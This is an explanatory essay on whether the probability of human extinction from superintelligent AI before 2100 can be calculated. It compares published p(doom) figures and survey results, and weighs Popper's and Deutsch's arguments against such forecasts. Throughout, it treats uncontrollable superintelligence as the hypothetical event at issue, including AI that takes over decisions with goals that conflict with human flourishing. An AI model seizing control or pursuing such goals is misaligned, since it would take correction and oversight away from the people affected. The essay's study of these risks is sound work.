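# Can the probability of human extinction from superintelligent AI before 2100 be calculated?

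## What a probability of extinction from AI means, and who has given one

Some AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters publish a percentage, nicknamed "p(doom)", for the chance that artificial intelligence will kill everyone. Most of them are thinking of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field, and fear that nobody could control it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) collected values from a confident 0%, which they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

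The estimates cover nearly every possible answer, which may suggest that nobody knows how to calculate the probability. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch go further and hold that nobody can, because the outcome depends on knowledge that people have not yet created. But some of the disagreement arises because people are estimating the probabilities of different events.

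### The event and its neighbours

In this report, the probability of extinction from AI means the probability that AI causes the death of every human being before 2100. Changing any part of this definition should change the probability.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes it from a merely catastrophic risk, which affects about a tenth of the world's population and leaves room for recovery. Because extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, a person who is consistent never gives extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe.

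Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, shows how much the choice of event matters. A user there, jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, posed the question with no particular cause attached, and in about October 2025 the combined answer of some 1,800 forecasters stood at 1%. For a fall in world population of at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, the site showed 33%. An older comparison, in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, has Metaculus at 0.3% for extinction, while a series of related questions implied 3.66% or 12.16%, depending on how one combined the forecasts, for a population fall of more than 95%. Going from "everyone" to "nearly everyone" multiplied the figure by at least twelve. (The questions drew different forecasters, so the ratio is loose.)

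The horizon matters for the same reason. A steady risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 7% between now and 2100, and to 9.5% over a full century. Yet people often quote figures with no horizon. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates from researchers who work or have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50%, with no date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It is hard to tell how far the three disagree without guessing at what their statements leave out.

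Williams's figure is a conditional probability: it supposes that something else is already the case. The commonest condition in this debate is that someone builds superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner's own formula makes the effect easy to see. They write

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do, arrives in the period. Given that, p₂ is the probability that it takes over the important decisions, and p₃ is the probability that its goals then conflict with human flourishing. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the probability that they later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If all four are one half, the sum is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. If the AI has already arrived, p₁ becomes 1 and the result rises to 37.5%. Growiec and Prettner also try p₁ = 1, p₂ =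 0.3, p₃ = 0.3 and p₄ = 0.5, which gives about 20%. Assuming arrival doesn't change this figure, because p₁ is already 1. Two people can therefore both say "about 20%" while their estimates of the risk once such AI exists differ by a factor of about two. The inputs are only illustrations, as Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four terms, and their "doom" includes permanent disempowerment as well as death.

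### Frequency, chance and credence

"Probability" is also ambiguous. An insurer that recorded 5 accidents for every 100 drivers last year has a frequency, which is a count of what happened divided by the number of cases. A fair die has a chance of one in six of landing on four. That chance is a property of the die and the way people throw it, and it would be the same even if the die were only ever thrown once. A voter who is 70% sure that a candidate will win next month's election, which will take place only once, has a credence, a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Her neighbour may read the same newspapers and be 55% sure without either of them having made a counting error.

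The published figures for extinction are credences, or degrees of belief. Nobody has data on how often species that built superintelligence went extinct, or has described a physical process that would give extinction a known chance. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which Ord, a philosopher whose estimates are among the best known, tells readers not to take his numbers as "completely objective" and offers them as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

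A credence can still be based on frequencies. The usual method is to choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and look up the base rate, which is how often the event occurred in that class. The choice is rarely obvious. For a 20-year-old driver in Naples, the insurer could use all drivers, drivers under 25, or drivers in Naples, and each class has its own base rate.

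Humans have survived natural risks for some 200,000 years, and Ord uses that record to set aside asteroids and supervolcanoes, as he explained to Lofthouse (2020) in *We're all playing Russian roulette*. The arithmetic strongly supports him. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the probability of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. But superintelligence existed in none of those centuries, so the record is of very little use for estimating the risk from it.

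### Grading a forecaster

A single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 70% right or wrong, but a long series of outcomes can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Scoring rules therefore grade each forecast against its outcome and reward confidence when it is justified.

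The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the candidate loses. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes q but states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has the same property but penalizes false certainty more heavily. A forecaster who gave 0% to an event that occurs gets an infinitely bad score.

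This kind of scoring fails for extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% probability of extinction before 2100 and another gives 10%. If people survive, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, and the first forecaster does better because lower scores are better. If everyone dies, the second would do better, with 0.81 against 0.98, but nobody would be left to calculate the scores. The only score anyone can ever receive is therefore p², where p is the forecast probability of extinction, and it is lowest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that Metaculus users can safely predict survival because "points won't matter if everybody dies". It is less clear whether users actually lower their forecasts for that reason.

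### The published figures

The cosmologist Martin Rees gave an early and famous number in his book *Our Final Century* (2003). Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes it as odds "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation will survive to the end of the century. Rees did not mean extinction. In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he described the event as a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and said he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. When an interviewer asked him in 2017 for the basis of the calculation, he replied, "Well, we can't really calculate it," and then put the risk of a very severe setback at 50% or more (Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny*). Those statements are consistent if the 50% is a credence, but they mean there is no derivation to check.

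In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the overall risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from climate change at one in a thousand. His overall figure is lower than Rees's one in two, but Ord told Lofthouse that "We're estimating different things": civilisation might recover from the collapse Rees had in mind, and Ord counted only events that would rule out recovery. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the shift from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects, that the race between large companies was bad, and that the new government interest was good. He gave no new figure for AI, saying that his old estimates were round numbers and that none of the risks had changed enough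 to alter them.

People tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the estimates. Growiec and Prettner report Ord's one in six as a probability of human extinction by 2100, which changes both the event and the time period. They also list 10–25% as the p(doom) of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Someone could give that estimate and still think extinction very unlikely.

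Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that progress in AI will one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5%, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reanalysed the data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question sets no date and also covers a future in which people live on without power, so the popular summary that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction this century is wrong.

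Grace and colleagues asked other respondents differently worded questions and got inconsistent answers. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean to 14.4%, as a time limit should. Another version asked only about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI. That is one way for AI to cause the outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome itself, yet its median was 10%, twice as high. The 2022 survey had shown the same inconsistency. Another question told respondents to assume that machines able to do every human task will exist. That assumption should, if anything, raise the estimated risk, yet the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcomes was only 9%. That question asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, a format that may explain the drop and, if so, can change the answer by nearly half.

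The earlier version of the survey paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), notes that the respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general, that framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of their answers, and that 15% of the people contacted took part. The survey's organisers still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024 with results "coming soon", but the figures in circulation are from 2023.

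The estimate also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend, so it was not a random sample. Kauk asked 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with much less spread. He thinks the models were mostly repeating what humans have written, including published polls.

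| Whose figure | Figure | Event | Horizon | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, in Vision | 50% | Setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, any cause | This century | 2003 | Personal judgement |
| Ord, in Lofthouse | 1 in 6 | Existential catastrophe, any cause | Next 100 years | 2020 | Personal judgement |
| Ord, in Lofthouse | 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | 2020; no new figure in 2024 | Personal judgement |
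| Metaculus users, on the question by jzima | 1% | Extinction, any cause | Before 2100 | About October 2025 | Combined forecast of some 1,800 people |
| Metaculus users, in Growiec and Prettner | 5%, about 3 points of it from AI | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | March 2026 | Mean of users' forecasts |
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, middle 90% from 0% to 70% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | None | 2023 | Survey, 1,321 answers |

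No row gives the probability of the event defined above, but participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did estimate it. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 3% among AI experts.

### Three complaints about the numbers

Critics of these figures make at least three separate claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

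The most radical view is that no such probability exists. The shape of a die and the way it is thrown determine its chance of landing on four. On this view, nothing in the present world determines the chance of an event that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Anyone who argues this still has to explain credences, or degrees of confidence, since a person can be 10% confident of something even if there is no objective chance for that 10% to match.

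Other critics accept that a probability exists but deny that anyone can know it. For example, the shape of a lopsided die gives it a definite chance of landing on four, even if it will be thrown only once, but an onlooker who can't weigh or test the die can't learn what that chance is.

The most modest criticism is that current estimates are unreliable. The survey results are good evidence for this, especially the estimate for the narrower event, which was twice the estimate for the wider one. The results do not establish either of the stronger claims. A hundred people guessing the number of beans in a jar may differ by a factor of ten, even though the jar holds a definite number that somebody could count.

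Each complaint therefore needs its own reply. Better questions and forecasters with a proven record might satisfy a critic who objects to the methods, but not one who thinks there is no quantity to estimate. None of the three complaints alone shows that the risk is small, so a reader who rejects Ord's one in ten because of one of them is left with no estimate rather than a low one.

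## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

The critics who say that nobody can know the probability of extinction from AI start from an argument that Karl Popper published in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He aimed it at "historicism", his name for Marxism and other theories in which history passes through fixed stages towards a known end. Historicists look for the laws or trends of history and use them to predict what will become of a society, much as astronomers use the laws of motion to predict an eclipse.

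The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, turned the argument against forecasts of superintelligence. (Longtermism is the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future.) Popper's five statements, which Masrani quotes in full, run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
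2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that would do for history what theoretical physics does for the planets.
5. The basic aim of the historicists is therefore misconceived, and historicism collapses.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the step to the third statement with Thomas Malthus, who argued that a growing population and finite resources would soon make mass starvation inevitable. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. Someone forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction is just as ignorant of what people will learn about controlling AI and about building more dangerous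 systems, so the example does not favor optimists.

Popper immediately limited the argument in two ways. First, it applies to historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. This limit is not much help here, because whether anyone builds a superintelligence, and whether anyone can control it, depends almost entirely on what people learn. Second, social scientists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and he gave economic theories as an example. Such conditional predictions might help more. Popper's examples of social laws include the claims that no government can introduce agricultural tariffs while also reducing the cost of living, and that no country can have full employment without inflation. He used them to illustrate the form of such laws, without vouching for the evidence.

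Some of Popper's admirers ignore these limits. Brett Hall, who popularises David Deutsch's ideas, had written that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, replied that people make such predictions all the time, such as that a landlord will be upset if the rent stops. He reads Popper as ruling out only predictions about the course of human history, and as allowing predictions of a specific event under specific conditions at a specific time. His examples come from the economist Javier Milei, who had just won Argentina's presidential election. Milei had forecast that if the government lifted its currency controls under certain conditions, inflation would be about 150% in one case and 450% in another. Masrani accepts that prediction but rejects Milei's forecast of an economic "singularity" with no stated date.

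The prediction "If someone builds a superintelligence by 2050, it will kill everyone before 2100" seems to pass this test because it has a condition and a date. Yet in his earlier essay, Masrani called "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) That forecast also has a date, so the two judgements are hard to reconcile.

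### Why a predictor cannot have its own results early

The argument depends mostly on the second statement. Popper found it convincing in itself, reasoning that if knowledge really grows, we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow. McDonough notes that Popper admitted this is not a logical proof. Popper said he had one, but that it was complicated and formal enough for many readers to doubt its significance.

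The proof appeared in *The Open Universe* (1982). Popper's target in that book is the idea, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that an intelligence which knew every law of physics and the exact present state of the universe could calculate the whole future. Popper credited the technique of the proof to a personal communication from Alan Turing, the founder of the theory of computation, which he had received in about 1950. Takacs, in a paper on free will and prediction, likewise concludes that a physical agent cannot predict its own future states, even if it runs on deterministic processes alone. Popper's proof applies to human scientists and calculating machines alike, according to the preface as quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*

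Popper assumes, for the sake of argument, that the world is deterministic and that the predictor knows all its laws and never makes a mistake. But the predictor is a physical thing, so it needs time to work, and its answer must take physical form, such as ink on paper or a pattern in a memory.

Suppose that at noon somebody asks a predictor what result it will have reached by one o'clock. It first needs a description of its own state at noon, which takes until, say, ten past to produce. Then it has to work out what it will do between noon and one. Because it will be doing this same calculation, it must follow every step of the calculation, including the steps in which it is following the steps. It therefore cannot finish before one o'clock, and its answer comes too late to be a prediction.

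If the predictor finds a shortcut and has the answer at half past twelve, then its prediction that it would first reach the answer at one was wrong. With or without a shortcut, it does not have a result before producing it.

Popper then applied the same reasoning to a group of predictors who exchange results, much as scientists do, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. He needed this extension because a historicist is trying to foresee what everybody will discover, not his own next thought. The proof also applies if the group hands the question to a computer, because the computer becomes another member of the group once scientists read its answers.

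The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made much the same point informally in a passage from *After Virtue* that Masrani reprints. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then stops because nobody is going to invent the wheel now that he has just done so. MacIntyre concludes that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, since the prediction has to contain the concept.

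The story depends on how detailed the prediction is. If the predictor had said only that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years, he could have been right without inventing anything.

### Predictors on the outside

The proof applies to a predictor, or a society, trying to predict its own future results. It does not rule out prediction by an outsider. A geometry teacher can foresee that her class will work out Pythagoras's theorem by Friday because she already knows the theorem. Similarly, an alien civilisation with better science than ours could in principle watch us and predict what we were about to discover.

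Popper's two replies to this in *The Open Universe* are weaker than the proof. The first is that announcing a prediction may change what people go on to do. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents helped bring about a prophecy by trying to escape it. A forecaster can avoid the effect by keeping the prediction in a sealed envelope. The second is that an outsider would need to know nearly everything that might influence the people's thinking, which is more than any human could know. That is a practical obstacle, however large, and doesn't make the prediction logically impossible.

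Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, draws a similarly modest conclusion from a related puzzle about a device built to do the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. No one can tell the device a correct prediction of its behaviour. Syrakos thinks this shows only that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to disprove it, though some philosophers have drawn large conclusions about determinism from it.

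The gap in the proof doesn't help much with predicting extinction, because we have no forecasts from outsiders, and the people who publish probabilities belong to the society whose discoveries they would have to foresee. The gap does show that the obstacle is the forecaster's position, so the future itself need not be unknowable to everyone.

### How far the proof reaches

Almost everyone accepts the first statement, that knowledge influences history, and the discovery of antibiotics is enough to support it. Philosophers have disagreed more about the other statements. Peter Urbach challenged all of Popper's arguments in a 1978 paper, "Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?", and a later critic raised two objections to the step that matters here.

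Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second statement is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has it now, but this definition can't show that there will be any such knowledge. A professor might tell his students that they won't know the right answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know an answer he doesn't know. His reason is true of whichever questions they get wrong, but it isn't evidence that they will get any wrong.

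This criticism is a little unfair to Popper, since he wrote "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge", and Mises Wire agrees that people will probably go on making unexpected discoveries. But to get from the first two statements to a conclusion about the future, Popper has to assume that important discoveries will continue and will go on changing history. That assumption is itself a forecast about the growth of knowledge, though it is vague and very likely true.

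The second objection is more serious. The claim that we can't predict the course of history may mean that we can't foresee all of its important developments, or that we can't foresee any of them. Popper's premises support the first reading. A critic in Mises Wire points out that this reading is compatible with a Marxist knowing that capitalism is doomed, though the critic doesn't believe that it is.

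A follower of Popper would answer that the fate of capitalism also depends on what people learn. In McDonough's example, capitalists could read Marx, see the faults he had found in their system, and change their practices to prevent the revolution. That is a strong reason not to be certain of the revolution, but not a reason to think that it had no probability, or that nobody in 1870 could reasonably have thought it more likely in one country than in another.

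The difference is between the content of a discovery and other facts about it. Take a computer that is working out the decimals of π. It cannot hold the digit it will reach at one o'clock until it has calculated that digit. Its operator can nevertheless say at noon roughly how many digits it will have by one, and can offer odds of one in ten that the last of them is a seven. The date and the likelihood are available although the content is not. (She can quote those odds because she has seen the digits behave this way over very long stretches. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so the example shows what the proof allows and doesn't supply a number.)

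People can sometimes predict that a discovery will be made without knowing its content. At the start of the twentieth century, people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Someone who knows nothing of the eventual theory could correctly predict today that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics with general relativity. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) thinks that much of future knowledge is inscrutable, but he sees no inherent problem in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, only in predicting what it will be. He also describes a general trade-off between how detailed a claim is and how sure we can be of it. We may guess that a tree is 25 feet tall, be fairly sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards.

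The proof does not rule out coarse forecasts, but experts can still do badly at them. Rescher recalls that Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Millikan was wrong, even though this was a yes-or-no question about his own subject.

The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books in 1983, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. That claim doesn't rule out predictions that give probabilities. Popper also argued against Laplace that tiny differences in the present can lead to enormous ones later, so nobody can say how accurately a predictor would need to measure the present. The weather is sensitive to small differences in this way, and meteorologists respond by giving a chance of rain.

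Popper thought that an unpredictable event could still have a probability. He held that a penny has a propensity, his word for a chance, of one half to land heads, although nobody can predict a single toss. This does not show that there is a propensity for the twenty-first century to end in extinction, but it does mean that Popper's authority alone cannot justify inferring that an event has no probability because it is unpredictable.

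Masrani's *A case against strong longtermism* argues that there are infinitely many possible futures and that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities over them. Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied that the same argument would stop him from estimating how many guests would come to his Christmas party the next day. There are also infinitely many possible versions of tomorrow, since his housemate might walk in and shout any whole number. Daniel can ignore nearly all of these differences because he only wants to know the number of guests. Someone who asks in which year transformative AI will arrive also wants one number. Daniel allowed that finding the right probabilities for AI might be "prohibitively hard", but thought this was an empirical matter that no mathematical argument about infinite sets could settle.

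His reply works equally well against a reading that stretches Popper's argument too far. "Everyone is dead" is a very coarse description. An enormous number of different discoveries could cause or prevent that outcome, and a forecaster can say how likely she thinks it is without describing any of them. Popper and MacIntyre proved that nobody can know a specific new idea before somebody has it, but not that a coarse outcome has no probability or that nobody can estimate one. Deutsch makes that further claim, which needs additional premises.

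### Laws and trends

Popper also thought the central mistake of historicism was to treat a trend as a law and extrapolate it as far into the future as one liked. A law, in his sense, holds everywhere and always, while a trend is a run of events that can stop when the conditions that sustain it change.

Masrani uses this distinction to answer another of Daniel's objections. Daniel had said that predicting the arrival of misaligned AI may be harder than predicting the climate in 2100, but that the two problems differ only in degree. Climate forecasters say what will happen if present trends continue without intervention. Daniel argued that an AI forecaster can likewise say how much a computer with the power of a human brain will cost in a given year if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continues. He added that the lack of any observed human-level AI did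 not set AI forecasting apart, because nobody had observed a world six degrees warmer either.

Masrani answers that climate forecasts and AI forecasts do differ in kind, because climate scientists have laws to work from and AI forecasters have only trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because gravity will still work then. Climate scientists can rely on the greenhouse effect and on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which implies that warmer air can hold more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Moore's law, despite its name, is a trend, and trends can stop. A parent whose child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two should not expect the child to be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani finds the same error in *The Population Bomb*, which forecast famines in the 1970s by assuming that population would keep growing exponentially and that no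 technical or social progress would intervene.

He is right about Moore's law, but there is a problem with the climate example. The temperature in 2100 depends on physics and on how much carbon people emit before then, which no law of nature determines. Daniel listed fusion power, carbon capture, batteries, solar cells, and relations between the United States and China among the factors. Several of these clearly depend on future knowledge, which Popper argued nobody can predict.

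Climate scientists deal with this by using scenarios. They assume several paths for future emissions, apply the same physics to each, and report how much warming would follow. These are conditional predictions, which Popper allowed. But anyone who wants a single unconditional probability that the world will be three degrees warmer in 2100 must also judge how likely each path is. Physics can't determine that, so the climate forecaster has to guess about technology and politics, as the AI forecaster does.

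Masrani half concedes this in an appendix. Drawing on the statistician Nate Silver, he treats climate predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead as practically meaningless, and defends only more modest findings, such as that more greenhouse gas will mean a warmer planet. He cites a 2008 survey in which 94% of climate scientists agreed that climate change was occurring, but only 19% thought that computer models did a good job of projecting sea-level rise fifty years ahead. Whether or not this is fair to the models, the difference in kind is now between two sorts of claim within climate science, so it can't also be the difference between climate science and AI. He also allows people to extrapolate a trend as long as they don't take it arbitrarily far, and how far is too far seems to be a question of degree.

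Part of his case still holds. A climate scientist who assumes a path for emissions can work out what follows from physics that people have tested for more than a century, such as the greenhouse effect. An AI forecaster can likewise assume that a company builds a superintelligence by a given method and with given safeguards, but no tested law connects that assumption to a probability that everyone dies. Daniel agreed that the discussion of climate change is much better grounded than the discussion of AI safety, and this seems to be the main reason. Without such a law, AI forecasters' numbers are weak. A good theory of how superintelligent systems behave would make them stronger, which could not happen if the task were logically impossible.

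## Deutsch's claim that the outcomes have no knowable probability

Someone could accept Popper's argument and still say that extinction is 10% likely, without knowing which discoveries would cause or prevent it. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) tries to rule out such estimates too. He argues that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" if new knowledge is going to affect the course of events significantly.

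Deutsch makes this claim in a chapter that is partly a reply to Martin Rees, who had argued that progress in many fields keeps creating new ways to destroy civilisation. In Rees's view, no single catastrophe has to be probable, because people run the risk again with each advance and need to be unlucky only once. He compared this to Russian roulette.

In Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, a player who spins the cylinder before every shot has a 5/6 chance of surviving one shot and a (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, chance of surviving ten. He can calculate this beforehand because he knows the possible outcomes and the chance of each, and nothing he thinks will change them. Deutsch argues that the future of civilisation can't be calculated this way because it depends on what people choose and on what they have yet to learn, so "the possible outcomes are not yet known, let alone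 their probabilities."

Deutsch gave a talk on the same theme in 2011, and one listener rejected his contrast between Russian roulette and the future of civilisation. In the online discussion *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, the listener wrote that guns and people both consist of particles, and that neither has a special property of "probability-ness". On this view, probability is just what we use to reason from incomplete information. The objection has some merit, because once the cylinder has stopped, the bullet's position is fixed, and "one in six" describes what the player doesn't know. But Deutsch can answer that we understand why a spinning cylinder stops at each chamber about equally often, while nobody has a comparable account of civilisations.

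### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch thinks that some things about the future can be predicted. He uses "prediction" for a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for any claim to know what is not yet knowable. A good explanation, in his sense, is hard to vary, which means that if its details are changed, it no longer explains what it was supposed to explain. Physicists predicted the first atomic explosion from a good explanation, although no one had ever seen one.

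Deutsch gave another example to the interviewer Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*. When Jules Verne wrote *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, nobody knew whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen ocean. Verne argued for land because there were more icebergs in the far south than in the far north, and icebergs break off glaciers, which form only on land. He didn't reason that explorers had found continents everywhere else and would therefore find one more.

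Deutsch regards predictions of this kind as conjectures whose rivals have not stood up to criticism, and he accepts that new knowledge might overturn any of them. Even the forecast of Mars's orbit assumes that people won't learn how to move the planet and decide to do it. He relies on the forecast anyway, because moving Mars would take an extreme change in human circumstances, whereas people are already changing the Earth's atmosphere.

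This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. Deutsch told Walker that we can't know which parts of the future will be affected by new knowledge, but he then made such a judgement to distinguish Mars from the atmosphere. "People probably won't move Mars this century" is a rough forecast of what future knowledge will do, and he made it without knowing any future discovery.

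### From unknown discoveries to unknown odds

Applied to human survival, Deutsch's argument has four premises, the third of which he infers from the first two:

1. Whether humanity survives depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet.
2. Nobody can know the content of that knowledge now.
3. So nobody knows the possible courses of events.
4. A probability requires a known set of possibilities and a good explanation that yields the chance of each.

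If all four are true, nobody can know the probability that humanity survives.

Deutsch means the first premise broadly. He counts political institutions and moral ideas as knowledge, along with science, and applies the premise even to natural disasters. He writes that many victims of cholera must have died within sight of a hearth that could have boiled their drinking water. He thinks their not knowing what to do explains their deaths more deeply than the disease does. The second premise is Popper's, and his proof supports it at least for specific discoveries.

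For the third, Deutsch asks what somebody in 1900 could have said about energy in the coming century. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew how to get useful power from it. A forecaster would have left nuclear power off the list of possibilities rather than calling it unlikely.

Then he supposes that the forecaster learns by magic that nuclear power is coming. She might now reason that by mid-century people will burn much less coal and oil, so carbon dioxide won't build up and the planet won't warm. She would be wrong again, because she can't know that an environmental movement will turn people against nuclear energy. Knowing about nuclear power isn't enough to predict warming, which also depends on political ideas that nobody has had yet.

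The example shows that she could not have listed the courses of events, but not that she could not have listed the outcomes. The question of whether anybody will be alive in 2100 has two possible answers, both already known. Deutsch's phrase "the possible outcomes are not yet known" fits a question such as "What will civilisation be like in 2100?" much better than it fits extinction. So for extinction, the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, particularly its demand for an explanation that yields the probabilities.

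Deutsch illustrates that demand mainly with asteroids. He told Walker that good explanations let us calculate the chance of a collision with a body from the asteroid belt over, say, the next thousand years. But he said there was no way of estimating the probability of a collision with an object from the Oort cloud (a distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system) or from elsewhere in the galaxy.

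"No way" seems too strong, because humanity's long record of survival puts at least a rough upper limit on the risk from natural dangers, including those whose origin nobody understands. Even the risk from asteroids is only partly calculable. Deutsch writes that a one-kilometre asteroid strikes about once every 250,000 years, which gives a roughly 0.03% chance that one is on course to hit Earth between now and 2100. He also says that people now know, for the first time, how to defend themselves against one. How many would die therefore depends on what people build and learn before it arrives, and by his own standard that has no knowable probability.

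Deutsch doesn't keep to the standard himself. A few sentences later he writes that we do not know the probability of an incurable natural plague, "but we may guess that it is unacceptably high", and he cites the Black Death as a reason. Calling a probability unacceptably high is a vague estimate, because it places the probability above some threshold. He bases that estimate on a past case rather than on an explanation that gives the probability.

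### His answer on Ord's one in six

Walker cited Toby Ord's figure and asked Deutsch whether we should use numbers like that to estimate existential risks and decide which to tackle first. "Basically, absolutely not," Deutsch replied, but he made an exception for probabilities that result from good explanations, such as the one for the asteroid belt.

Deutsch said that much of the rest of *The Precipice*, which he had not finished, consisted of good arguments and proposals, though some was "lost behind the mist of prophecy". He thinks many writers put strong arguments in Bayesian terms, as probabilities that they revise in the light of evidence, because the language is prestigious. In his view, the arguments would be just as strong without it. A reader who agrees can accept Ord's reasons for worrying about engineered pandemics and still reject his estimate of one in thirty.

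Ord's overall figure matches the odds in Russian roulette, as Lofthouse notes, citing a remark by Rees. But Ord offered his figure only as a credence and never claimed to have calculated it by counting possible outcomes, so Deutsch may seem to have refuted a claim that nobody made.

Deutsch answered this in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, when Walker asked both guests about p(doom). Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thought it generally reasonable to put a number on one's confidence, though perhaps not in cases of "spectacular ignorance", where people may in effect be picking numbers at random. Deutsch said that we have expectations of various strengths but that a number adds nothing to them. In his view, an argument about somebody's p(doom) is about the contents of that person's brain and has nothing to do with "the real probability, which is unknowable".

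That phrase implies that a real probability exists but we can't find it out. Yet a moment later Deutsch said that talk of probability makes no sense when we are merely ignorant of the facts, which is closer to saying that no such probability exists. It isn't clear which claim his argument needs. His more basic disagreement with Ord is about whether a degree of confidence should be given a number at all.

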